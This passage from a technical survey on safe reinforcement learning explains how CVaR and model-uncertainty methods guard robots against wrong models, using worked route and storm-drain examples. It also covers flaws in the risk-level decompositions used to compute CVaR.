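Other sets of models include events with zero nominal probability. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a distance r of the nominal one. This distance depends on how far probability moves, so an adversary can move a small amount to an outcome that the nominal model excludes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes a worst case that can move a fraction q of the probability a distance r/q, so a smaller fraction can move further. If costs have no upper limit, this adds r to the worst expected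 cost and r/α to the worst CVaR.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) combines a risk measure with protection against a wrong model. At each step, the agent evaluates the worst case of a risk measure such as CVaR over a Wasserstein ball based on squared movements. The protection against unforeseen outcomes comes from the ball, not from CVaR. For a ball of radius r, the worst-case CVaR exceeds the nominal CVaR by r/√α, which is about 4.5r at α = 0.05. The agent's risk preferences determine the radius. Coache and Jaimungal test the method on a portfolio problem, so its value for physical safety is still an open question.

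One can also bound the absolute difference between the two distributions. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) does this for agents that can't fully observe their state and plan with a simplified model. If the nominal and true probabilities of exceeding any threshold never differ by more than η, and no cost is above b, then for η < α

true CVaR_α ≤ (η/α) b + (1 − η/α) × nominal CVaR_{α−η}

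The adversary here moves probability η to the largest possible cost, even if that cost has zero probability under the nominal model. If the accident rate on route A is off by at most 0.01, the bound is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30, which equals the CVaR at an accident rate of 0.03.

But absolute errors can add up to more than the tail probability α within a few steps. If two models can differ by 0.01 on each transition, their trajectory distributions can differ by 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06 after six steps. This exceeds α = 0.05, so the bound is just b. The CVaR guarantee held for 301 steps under a 1% relative error, but for a rare transition, assuming a 1% relative error is much stronger than assuming an absolute error of 0.01. A transition with nominal probability 0.0001 and true probability 0.01 has an absolute error below 0.01, but its true probability is 100 times the nominal one.

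### A cautious bound and a fragile estimate

When the accident rate on route A rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the expected cost rises from 1 to 1.5 and CVaR at level 0.05 rises from 20 to 30. An error of that size in the accident rate therefore changes CVaR by 20 times as much as it changes the expected cost.

This equals the upper limit of 1/α times the Wasserstein distance, which *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) proves for CVaR. *RAMAC* (2025), which covers learning from recorded data, proves a similar bound for a change of policy, based on the range of possible outcomes and the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities. The same argument applies to a change in the outcome probabilities, and on route A it gives a bound of 50 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 10, which equals the actual increase.

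Rare but very large costs make matters worse. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) considers costs that have no upper limit but whose average square, for instance, is at most B. Shifting a fraction q of the probability can then change the CVaR by √(Bq)/α. With B = 1 and α = 0.05, an overlooked 1% chance of a cost of 10 raises the CVaR from 0 to 2. Making the possible error ten times smaller requires making q a hundred times smaller.

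An agent that learns its own transition model faces the same amplification. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) bounds how much such an agent loses while it learns, compared with the best policy. The part of the bound due to errors in the transition model has a factor of 1/α.

CVaR can protect against model error when used as an upper bound on the true expected cost, yet be more sensitive to that error when used to estimate the true CVaR. On route A, the nominal CVaR at level 0.05 is 20, far above the true expected cost of 1.5 at an accident rate of 0.03. But the true CVaR at the same level is now 30, so the nominal value is too low by a third. The nominal value does bound the true CVaR at the milder level 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, which is exactly 20. A designer who needs the true CVaR at level 0.05 to stay within budget must therefore constrain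 the nominal CVaR at a smaller level, 0.05/1.5 ≈ 0.033.

*Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems* (Shao, Gupta and Haskell, 2022) gives conditions under which a small change in the model changes the optimal value of a per-step risk measure only slightly, in some cases with explicit constants. Expected costs have the same property under similar conditions, so this stability is no reason to prefer a risk measure to a mean.

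### The constraint does the protecting

Once both have converged, a distributional critic and an ordinary one give the same mean. If the only constraint is that the expected cost stay below 1, route A satisfies it under either critic, and both estimates are off by the same amount if the accident rate turns out to be 0.05. The distributional critic does represent the accident, but an agent that uses only the mean ignores this information. If the designer instead requires the CVaR at level 0.4 to be at most 1, the agent must take route B, because route A's CVaR is 2.5.

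This kind of protection also does not require a distribution. A robust MDP or a tightened budget provides it using one number per state, and so does CVaR applied at every step, by Osogami's equivalence.

A designer can use the distribution to work out how wrong the model would have to be before a given policy became unacceptable, because one distribution gives the bound for every K. For the depot that sends the robot along either route at random, the nominal CVaR at level 1/K is 1 + 0.49K for any K between about 2 and 100. If the largest tolerable expected cost is 3, the policy is acceptable as long as the true model makes no trajectory more than about 4.1 times as likely as predicted. With only the mean, which is 1, the designer could justify a factor of only 3.

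## Putting the distribution over models

A designer who doubts the nominal model can list several candidate models and give each a probability. Suppose the accident rate on route A is either 0.02 or 0.06, and the designer considers both equally likely. An accident costs 50, so the expected cost of a trip is 1 under the first model and 3 under the second.

Route A now has two distributions. The distribution of outcomes describes a single trip, which costs 50 with probability 0.04 and otherwise nothing. The distribution of expected costs describes the designer's uncertainty about the average cost per trip, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Both distributions have a mean of 2, but data change them differently. The table shows how they change if accidents occur at a rate of exactly 0.02 and the designer updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Both CVaRs are at level 0.05.

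| Trips observed | Accidents | Probability that the rate is 0.06 | CVaR of expected cost | CVaR of one trip's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 40 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.022 | 1.9 | 20.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | below 0.00000001 | 1.0 | 20 |

After 1,000 trips, the designer is almost certain that the expected cost is 1, but one trip in fifty still ends in an accident. A constraint that allows for uncertainty about the expected cost therefore becomes less cautious as the designer learns, and with a budget of 1 it eventually permits route A. A limit of 1 on the CVaR of outcomes would still rule the route out.

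### A risk measure over models

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the expected-cost constraint but make the expectation cautious about the model. For each state and action they assume a distribution μ(s, a) over candidate transition probabilities p. Every candidate implies an average future cost, and a risk measure ρ combines these averages into one number:

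Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ_{p∼μ(s,a)}( E_{s′∼p}[ Q_c(s′, a′) ] )

Here Q_c(s, a) is the cautious expected cost of taking action a in state s, and a′ is the policy's next action. The equation for the reward has the same form but uses ρ⁺(X) = −ρ(−X) instead of ρ, which gives more weight to models with low reward. The agent maximises the cautious reward while keeping the cautious cost within its budget.

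This recursion averages over ordinary chance, so it avoids the worst overestimates produced by applying CVaR to outcomes at every step. For the robot that makes ten moves, each with a 0.05 chance of a scrape, that method gave a total of 10. If all candidate models agree on the 0.05, this recursion gives the mean, 0.5.

The risk measure must be a coherent distortion risk measure. A distortion risk measure sorts the candidates from worst to best and gives the worst fraction u a total weight of g(u), where g rises from 0 to 1. The plain mean has g(u) = u, and CVaR has g(u) = min(u/α, 1). The measure is coherent if g is concave, which means it multiplies a worse candidate's probability by at least as large a factor as a better candidate's. In their main experiments, Queeney and Benosman use the Wang transform, g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.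 On route A, this transform raises the weight of the 0.06 model from 0.5 to 0.77, which gives a cautious expected cost of 2.55.

### The robust MDP behind it

Queeney and Benosman prove that both recursions are robust Bellman equations. Because ρ is a coherent risk measure, it can be written in a dual form, as the largest average that an adversary can produce by reweighting the candidates within limits set by g. A weighted average of the candidates' transition probabilities is itself a model, so the permitted reweightings define a set of transition probabilities for each state and action, and ρ corresponds to the worst member of that set. Both updates are therefore contractions with factor γ.

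The theorem guarantees that the true expected cost is at most the computed one if this set contains the true transition probabilities at every state and action. The set may exclude some of the designer's candidate models, so including a dangerous model among the candidates does not necessarily protect the agent against it. With the Wang transform, the set for route A contains accident rates from 0.029 to 0.051. It excludes 0.06, although the designer gave that rate a probability of one half, and if 0.06 is correct, the true expected cost of 3 exceeds the computed 2.55. CVaR at any level up to 0.5 would cover the whole range from 0.02 to 0.06.

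### Training without an adversary

Robust training usually requires an adversary or a simulator that can produce many environments. Queeney and Benosman need only ordinary recordings from one environment. Each update has four steps:

1. Take a recorded transition from s to s′.
2. Make five altered versions of s′ by stretching or shrinking each coordinate of the move by a random amount of up to 20%.
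3. For each version, add the immediate cost to γ times the critic's estimate at the altered state.
4. Sort the five results from the highest cost to the lowest, and average them with weights 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06.

The weights come from the Wang transform. The method does not search for a worst case, and the agent never has to take a deliberately harmful action.

The simplicity of the alterations also limits them. In Lobel and Parr's two-state example, the recorded agent never leaves its harmless state. A move of length zero still has length zero after stretching, so no candidate model includes the slip.

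### Tests on altered robots

The tests used five simulated tasks in which a cart balances a pole or a robot walks or runs on two or four legs. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, of which at most 100 were allowed to break the safety rule, such as a limit on joint speed. After training in one environment, the policies were tested in versions with a pole up to 25% longer or shorter, a torso one third to five thirds of its normal length, or a torso 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal density. All methods used the same constrained learning algorithm. The table shows cost and reward relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning.

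| Training method | Policies within budget | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model uncertainty, Wang transform | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Model uncertainty, plain average | 74% | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as in the test | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |

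Domain randomisation trains the agent across many simulators with different physical parameters. It worked well when the designer varied the parameter that later changed, but hardly at all when the designer varied a different one, such as friction instead of torso length. With Queeney and Benosman's method, the designer didn't have to know in advance which parameter would change. Adversarial training, in which an adversary chose the action 5% of the time, was about as safe overall as their method. It did better on the four-legged robot and worse on the other three tasks.

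Most of the gain in safety came from including several models rather than from being cautious about them. A plain average over the altered transitions raised the share of safe policies by 23 percentage points, and the Wang transform added another 6. Larger alterations made the agent even safer but reduced its reward.

One policy in five still exceeded the budget. This is consistent with the theorem, because a longer torso may change the robot's motion in a way that no permitted average of stretched moves matches, and because the critics are neural networks that only approximate the equations.

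### Carrying the whole distribution of expected costs

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the full distribution instead of reducing it to one number at every step. Their models come from a posterior, which is the distribution over models that remains after the agent has updated on its data. Written for costs, their equation is

V(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

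where P is a model drawn from the posterior and the sum runs over all next states. To sample from V, one draws a model and averages over the next states, instead of drawing a single next state as for Z. The result for route A is therefore 1 or 3, never 0 or 50.

Luis and colleagues prove that the corresponding update on distributions is a contraction with factor γ in the Wasserstein distance. Its fixed point is the distribution of expected values under the posterior. A designer can compute a CVaR from this distribution, although Luis and colleagues are mainly interested in exploration, where an agent looks for actions whose value it doesn't yet know.

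The proof requires that the posterior treat each state and action independently, that the agent never visit a state twice, and that every run end within a fixed number of steps. Without these conditions, P(s′ | s) and V(s′) can depend on the same unknown probability, and the update does not account for this dependence.

This can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose that in the two-state example the slip probability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, and is the same at every step. The true expected cost is either 0 or 66.4. Because the agent stays in the same state for many steps, repeated updates in effect draw a new slip probability each time, and the draws average out. The updates converge to a distribution with a mean of 49.7 and a standard deviation of only about 2.5, which makes the worse model's cost of 66.4 look nearly impossible. Queeney and Benosman's recursion also treats each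 step separately, but with CVaR at level 0.05 it uses the worse slip probability every time and correctly returns 66.4.

Luis and colleagues found milder errors in their tests. In a small example, the errors grew with the correlation but stayed fairly small. In a grid of three connected rooms, the estimated quantiles were usually most accurate near the median and least accurate at the extremes. A safety constraint on the tail would depend on the extreme quantiles.

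### When all candidates share an error

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which domain randomisation fails even though every simulator is close to reality. With γ = 0.99, suppose an action leads either to a state that costs 1 per step forever or to a harmless state. The probability of the costly state is 0.55 in every simulator but 0.60 in reality. The expected cost is then 54.5 in simulation and 59.4 in reality, so a constraint checked in simulation with a budget of 54.5 permits the action. Because the expected cost is the same in every simulator, a risk measure over the simulators also returns 54.5, however risk-averse it is.

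One remedy is a Wasserstein ball, which can include transitions that the nominal model rules out. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski, 2024) puts a ball of radius δ around the nominal transition probabilities for each state and action. For a fixed policy, it bounds the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal state. The search over infinitely many distributions becomes a finite convex program, which standard solvers can handle.

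The bound doesn't require probabilities over models, but it does require a finite set of states and a reliable radius. It also depends on the distance between states. If the costly state in the example is 1 unit from the harmless one, a radius of δ = 0.05 covers the error. If it is 10 units away, the same radius lets only 0.005 of the probability move there.

SPiDR instead adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong. Let D(s, a) be the largest Wasserstein distance between a simulator's next-state distribution and the real one, and let L be the most that the real expected cost can change per unit of distance between states. An error at one step then changes the expected cost by at most γLD, so a penalty of that size at every step is enough to cover it. In the example, L is 100 and D is 0.05, so the penalty is 4.95 and the penalised cost is 59.4, equal to the real cost.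 The paper's penalty is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it is also sufficient. As and colleagues prove that any policy within budget under their penalised cost is also within budget in reality.

Computing D requires knowing the real dynamics, so in practice the method tries the same action in several simulators and adds up the variances of the predicted coordinates of the next state. The penalty is λ times this total. A further theorem shows that the total can bound D with high probability, up to error terms, if the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators. The theorem measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real dynamics allow a transition to which that average gives zero probability. It also assumes that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. Without that assumption, deterministic simulators that shared the same error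 would produce no penalty.

The designer has to tune λ, but SPiDR kept the measured costs within budget on a small race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Domain randomisation stayed within budget in simulation but exceeded it on both machines. With Queeney and Benosman's method, the Go1 followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. That comparison used the older method's default settings, and the two methods performed similarly on the simulated tasks that the older one was designed for.

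### Unfamiliar predictions as violations

Worst-case planners can use model uncertainty too. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy work with robots that see through cameras. A world model, a neural network trained on recordings, compresses the images into a short list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts how z will change. Its predictions can be badly wrong outside its training data. In one example, the recordings never showed a car entering a forbidden region, and the world model predicted that the car would jump from there to a safe place.

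To detect such predictions, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement u. They subtract the noise that each network already expects, so that u reflects ignorance instead of chance. If u exceeds a threshold u₀, the prediction counts as a violation:

h̃(z, u) = max{ h(z), κ(u − u₀) }

where κ is a positive scaling constant. They then solve the discounted safety Bellman equation with h̃ in place of h. The resulting filter steers the robot away from known failures and also from situations that the world model can't predict.

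The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which calibrates a cutoff on held-out data. With a chosen probability, at least a chosen share of the transitions in a new trajectory from the same source as the recordings will fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many dangerous unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. Seo and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for the system as a whole. Their recursion also averages over random next states, so it can understate the expected worst violation even when the world model is accurate.

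In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the task policy failed 41% of the time on its own, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the new filter. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. A version that didn't separate ignorance from noise failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished. This supports separating the two, since treating noise as ignorance made the robot stop far more often for little extra safety.

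### Combining both distributions

An agent can also represent the distribution of outcomes and its uncertainty about the model together. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train an agent in many simulators with a critic that learns the distribution of accumulated cost. A second network estimates from recent experience which kind of environment the agent is in. This estimate is poor at first, so the agent judges actions by the average of the cost quantiles above a level η. As the estimate improves with more data, η falls and the agent becomes less cautious.

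In new simulated environments, the agent's average cost on a navigation task with a cost limit of 10 was 8.9, compared with 11.2 for SPiDR and 35.9 for domain randomisation. It also earned more reward than SPiDR. When the agent started without the extra caution, its cost exceeded the limit until it had gathered enough data.

The safety theorem assumes that the real environment comes from the same distribution as the training simulators. It also requires the cost saved by raising η to be at least the cost that a wrong estimate of the environment could add. Han and Feng calibrate both quantities in simulation. Raising η can offset a wrong estimate only if costs vary enough once the environment is fixed. If they hardly vary, their upper tail is close to their mean, and raising η adds little margin however wrong the estimate is.

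## Can a tail constraint be optimised step by step?

Han and Feng's agent judges each action by the upper quantiles of its accumulated cost. Comparing actions is easy once the agent has those distributions, but each distribution depends on later actions, which the agent chooses in the same way. With expected costs, choosing the best action in every state produces the best overall plan, which is why the Bellman equation with a minimum works, but choosing actions this way generally does not produce the best plan under CVaR.

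### When a small error changes the action

Distributional updates converge if the policy is fixed. If each update also selects the action with the lowest mean, a small error can change the selected action and replace the whole distribution.

Suppose the delivery robot drives from a depot to a junction at no cost and then takes route A or route B. Under two guesses at the cost distributions, route B always costs 1 and route A has an accident with probability 0.02, but an accident costs 49 under the first guess and 51 under the second. The guesses are 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 apart in Wasserstein distance. Route A has a mean cost of 0.98 under the first guess and 1.02 under the second, so the update selects route A under the first and route B under the second. It then passes the selected route's distribution back to the depot. With γ = 0.9, the two distributions at the depot are 1.75 apart, over forty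 times the original distance. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* uses an example of this kind to prove that the update is not a contraction.

The expected costs still converge. At the depot they are 0.88 and 0.90, closer together than before. But if an accident costs exactly 50, the two routes tie, and the update may select route A in one round and route B in the next. The depot's expected cost then stays at 0.9 while its CVaR at level 0.05 jumps between 18 and 0.9. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) notes that such ties can leave the result of a greedy update undetermined. This is harmless for an agent that minimises only expected cost, but it is a problem for a designer who wants to use the same critic to measure tail risk.

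### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

Choosing actions by their CVaR causes a different problem. Suppose a robot receives one of two jobs each day, with equal probability. On the first job, the robot can play safe, which costs 100, or gamble, which costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The second job always costs 90. The numbers come from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023), with each cost equal to 100 minus the paper's reward.

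| CVaR at level 0.75 | Play safe | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot knows its job | 96.7 | 100 |
| After it receives the first job | 100 | 80 |

In the morning the robot should plan to play safe, but if it receives the first job and then recalculates CVaR, it will prefer to gamble. Researchers call this time inconsistency. The preference changes because the set of cases that count as the worst 75% changes, even though the robot has learned nothing new about the gamble's odds. In the morning, the plan to gamble has a cost of 150 on 20% of days, 90 on 50% and zero on 30%. The worst 75% of days include only 5 of the 30 percentage points of zero-cost days, so the gamble's good outcomes do little to lower the CVaR. Once the first job has arrived, the days with a cost of 90 are no longer possible, and many more of the zero-cost outcomes fall within the worst 75%.

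The plan to play safe satisfies a limit of 98 on the morning CVaR. A robot that recalculates after receiving its job will gamble and exceed the limit, even though it minimises CVaR at every point.

Chapman and colleagues describe two responses. One treats the problem as a game between the agent and its future selves. The other is pre-commitment, in which the agent chooses a plan at the start and never revises it. Pre-commitment suits a safety limit that applies to the whole run, because the designer set the limit from the starting point. The plan is optimal only from that point, although Chapman and colleagues cite work in which such plans also performed well later on, especially over short horizons. With expected cost or the average of an exponential of the cost, a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal later. The same is true of CVaR applied afresh at every step, but that criterion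 is much harsher.

### Carrying a risk level

An agent could keep to its plan if its state recorded how cautious it should now be. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed recording a risk level y, which starts at α and changes as the run unfolds. Their method builds on an identity that holds for a fixed policy:

CVaR_y( Z(s) ) = c(s, a) + γ max_ξ Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{yξ(s′)}( Z(s′) )

The weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/y, and the products p(s′)ξ(s′) sum to 1. The new level yξ(s′) is the share of outcomes from s′ that belong to the worst fraction y overall.

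For the gambling robot at α = 0.5, the worst half of days is the 20% of days that cost 150 and the 30% that cost 90. These are 0.4 of the days with the first job and 0.6 of the days with the second, so the new risk levels are 0.4 and 0.6. The identity gives 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 90 = 114, which is the correct CVaR.

To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues added a minimum over actions:

V(s, y) = minₐ { c(s, a) + γ max_ξ Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }

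The risk level lies between 0 and 1 whatever the size of the costs, so a fairly small grid can cover it. Solving the problem once also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level. The update is a contraction because, for any fixed action and weights, it takes γ times an average of the next values. Many later papers adopted the method, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles.

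### Converging to the wrong answer

Hau and colleagues proved that the recursion can give the wrong value however fine the grid is. In the two-job example at α = 0.5, let ζ be the fraction of the worst half of days that comes from the first job. With these probabilities, ζ is also the robot's risk level at the start of that job. The table shows the average cost for several values of ζ, counting each job's highest-cost outcomes first.

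| ζ | Play safe | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The CVaR of each action is the largest number in its column, which is 100 for playing safe and 114 for gambling. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 100. But the recursion first takes the lower cost at each value of ζ and then takes the maximum of those, so it returns 96, which no policy achieves.

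In effect, the recursion lets the robot choose an action after seeing which cases the adversary has picked. In reality the robot has to choose first, and which days make up the worst half depends on its choice. Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier authors overlooked the error because the identity is correct for a fixed policy, where there is no action left to choose.

The recursion can underestimate the best achievable CVaR but never overestimates it, which makes the error dangerous for a safety constraint. With a limit of 98, the recursion's value would meet the constraint even though no policy does. The recursion can still be useful for ruling tasks out, because if its value exceeds the limit, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

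The method can also select the wrong action. In a second example, with three actions, it predicts a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, again measured as 100 minus the reward. The action it selects has a CVaR of 100, while the best action has a CVaR of 50. Hau and colleagues show that increasing one of the payoffs can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that the loss can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

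A similar decomposition from 2022 for the entropic value at risk fails even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues correct it for that case, but the corrected version still can't be used to find the best policy. The method does work for a quantile. A quantile is at most z if the probability of exceeding z is small enough, and the agent can divide this permitted probability among the next states. The agent chooses both the division and the actions for the same purpose, so the order of these choices doesn't matter.

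### Why the risk level misleads

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, ask when the recursion gives the right value for a policy that depends on the risk level. They show that it does so exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point of every possible run under three conditions:

1. The level starts at α and ends at α times the weight that the true worst case gives to that run.
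2. The levels at the possible next states average to the present level.
3. At each assigned level, the policy selects the action that the run actually contains.

The two-job example violates these conditions. The recursion's policy plays safe at risk levels up to 0.6 and gambles above that. It reaches the first job at level 0.6, so it plays safe. The worst half of days are then exactly the days with the first job, so the first two conditions require a level of 1 there. At level 1 the policy would gamble, which contradicts the third condition. The reported CVaR is 96, but the true CVaR is 100. The two actions tie at 0.6, and if the robot broke the tie by gambling, the true CVaR would be 114.

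A policy that ignores the risk level always satisfies the third condition, which is why the identity is reliable for ordinary policies. For other policies, checking the conditions requires the true worst-case weights, so the designer still has to evaluate the policy separately.

Godbout and Durand also prove that one policy of this kind can't always be optimal for every starting level. In Hau and colleagues' three-action example, the best action is the second at α = 0.25, the third at α = 0.5 and the first at α = 0.75, but the consistent risk level at the moment of choice is 0.5 in all three cases. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the risk level can't choose differently in the three cases, so no algorithm can find one that is optimal for all three starting levels. Godbout and Durand recommend training a policy for one chosen level instead. They leave open whether,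 for a single level, there is always a risk-dependent policy that the recursion evaluates correctly.

### Remembering the cost so far

A reliable method starts from the general formula for CVaR, with the trial threshold now called k:

CVaR_α(Z) = min_k { k + (1/α) E[ max(Z − k, 0) ] }

The agent minimises over policies, and the formula minimises over k. These two minimisations can be done in either order, which avoids the problem that made the previous method fail. For each k, the agent finds the policy with the lowest expected excess over k, and the designer then picks the k that gives the formula its lowest value.

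The excess depends on the total cost, so the agent has to remember what it has already incurred. With discounting, it can store the remaining threshold. If W(s, k) is the lowest expected excess over k from state s, then

W(s, k) = minₐ γ E[ W( s′, (k − c(s, a))/γ ) ]

The threshold shifts at each step as it does in the equation for the probability of exceeding a budget. The update averages the next values and multiplies them by γ, so it is a contraction even though it chooses actions. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) credits the approach to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who introduced it for CVaR in 2011.

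In the two-job example at α = 0.75, the quantity k + (1/α) E[max(Z − k, 0)] has the following values.

| k | Play safe | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126.7 | 100 |
| 90 | 96.7 | 106 |
| 100 | 100 | 113.3 |

The lowest value, 96.7, occurs at k = 90 with the safe action and is the true optimum. At α = 0.5, the same procedure gives 100, whereas the risk-level recursion gave 96.

Keeping k fixed also stops the robot from changing its plan. When it receives the first job, the expected excess over 90 is 10 if it plays safe and 0.4 × 60 = 24 if it gambles, so it sticks to the morning's plan.

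The same formula turns a tail constraint into an expected-cost constraint. The CVaR is at most d exactly when some k satisfies

E[ max(Z − k, 0) ] ≤ α (d − k)

For a fixed k, the tail constraint limits the average of a cost incurred at the end of the run. If the state includes the cost so far, the designer can use the linear programme or the multiplier method from the expected-cost approach, and repeat the calculation for different values of k. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, mention earlier algorithms that update a multiplier on an enlarged state.

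Suppose route A earns the robot more than route B, and the CVaR of the robot's cost at level 0.05 may be at most 10. With k = 1, the expected excess may be at most 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Route A has an expected excess of 0.02 × 49 = 0.98 and route B has none, so the robot may take route A at random on about 46% of trips. As with expected-cost budgets, the limit applies to the mixture, and each trip along route A still has a CVaR of 20.

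The method needs a larger state because it tracks the cost so far, which can take a wide range of values, especially on long runs. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so Godbout and Durand still see practical appeal in using one, if someone can find a version that gives correct answers.

### The CVaR of the worst violation

For the worst violation M, the agent needs to remember the largest level so far instead of the accumulated cost. Chapman, Fauß and Smith use this to compute what they call risk-averse safe sets. A state belongs to the set if some policy keeps the CVaR of M from that state at or below a chosen limit r. With m for the largest level so far and a horizon of N steps, their algorithm is as follows:

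1. Fix a threshold k.
2. At the final step, set J_N(s, m) = max{ max{h(s), m} − k, 0 }.
3. Work backwards with J_t(s, m) = minₐ E[ J_{t+1}( s′, max{m, h(s)} ) ].
4. Read J₀ at the starting state, with m at its lowest possible value.
5. Repeat for other thresholds, and take the smallest value of k + J₀/α.

The third step adds a choice of action to the exact recursion for the expected worst violation. The results for all thresholds can be reused for any α and any r. To act, the agent keeps the k that was best at the start and updates m as it goes. The proof that an optimal policy exists requires that the costs are bounded and continuous, the dynamics are continuous, and the set of actions is closed and bounded. It needs no discount because the horizon is finite.

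Chapman, Fauß and Smith run the backward pass separately for each threshold k. A single pass would be enough, because max{M − k, 0} equals max{M, k} − k. Replacing the final value in step 2 with max{h(s), m} makes the result at m = k the lowest expected value of max{M, k}. Subtracting k then gives J₀ for that threshold. The agent has to start its memory at k instead of the lowest possible level.

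### A faster bound, and a test on storm drains

In earlier work, Chapman and colleagues avoided the extra state variable by using an upper bound:

CVaR_α(M) ≤ (1/β) log( (1/α) E[ Σ exp(β h(sₜ)) ] )

The sum of exponentials replaces the maximum, since the largest term dominates the sum when β is large. The expectation is now an ordinary expected sum, so one standard MDP solution covers every α and every r. Any state that passes the test under this bound belongs to the safe set.

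The bound can be loose. If h is never negative and a run has 21 time points, then with β = 20 and α = 0.05 the bound is at least log(21/0.05)/20 = 0.30, even if no violation occurs. A larger β reduces this excess but also pushes the bound towards the largest possible violation, so the designer has to compromise. The bound is also never below the entropic value at risk of M, which is more pessimistic than CVaR.

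Chapman, Fauß and Smith compared the two methods on a simulated stormwater system. A valve connects two tanks, and random runoff flows into both for an hour, divided into 20 steps. If the water rises above 3 feet in the first tank or 4 feet in the second, the excess enters a combined sewer, which can overflow and release untreated sewage. The violation level h is the height above these limits, or zero if the water is below them, so a wide margin on one run can't offset an overflow on another.

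The table shows how much each of three design changes enlarged the computed safe set for a limit of r = 1 foot.

| Design change | Exact, α = 0.99 | Bound, α = 0.99 | Exact, α = 0.05 | Bound, α = 0.05 | Exact, α = 0.00005 | Bound, α = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump instead of valve | 93% | 260% | 210% | 360% | 900% | 1,400% |
| Second tank 20% larger | 34% | 93% | 71% | 130% | 330% | 530% |
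| Extra outlet in first tank | 7.9% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 5.9% | 5.4% | 3.1% |

Both methods rank the changes in the same order, but the bound overstates the benefit of the pump and the larger tank. At α = 0.99, where CVaR is almost the mean, the pump nearly doubles the safe set. A designer who looked only at that column would miss that the pump more than triples the safe set at α = 0.05. The percentages are higher at small α partly because the baseline safe set is smaller there.

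The bound took about 10 minutes per design on a laptop. The exact method took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores for all four designs, although its code was not optimised beyond running parts of it in parallel. The paper recommends using the bound to screen many designs and the exact method to study the few that look promising. This system has only two state variables, and the running maximum adds a third, so a grid is still practical.

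### Which objectives work

Pires and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of memory. They call the remembered quantity the stock. It starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and after each step the agent adds the latest cost and divides by γ:

c_{t+1} = (c_t + cost)/γ

At any time t, the stock plus the discounted future cost equals the sum of the initial stock c₀ and the total discounted cost Z, divided by γᵗ. The agent can therefore judge the whole run from its current stock and the cost still to come. For CVaR, the designer sets c₀ = −k, and the agent minimises the expected value of max(c₀ + Z, 0).

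Their method stores a full distribution of future cost for each state and stock. It adds the stock to each action's distribution, then selects the action with the best result. Moghimi and colleagues summarise the two properties of the objective that determine whether this finds the best policy.

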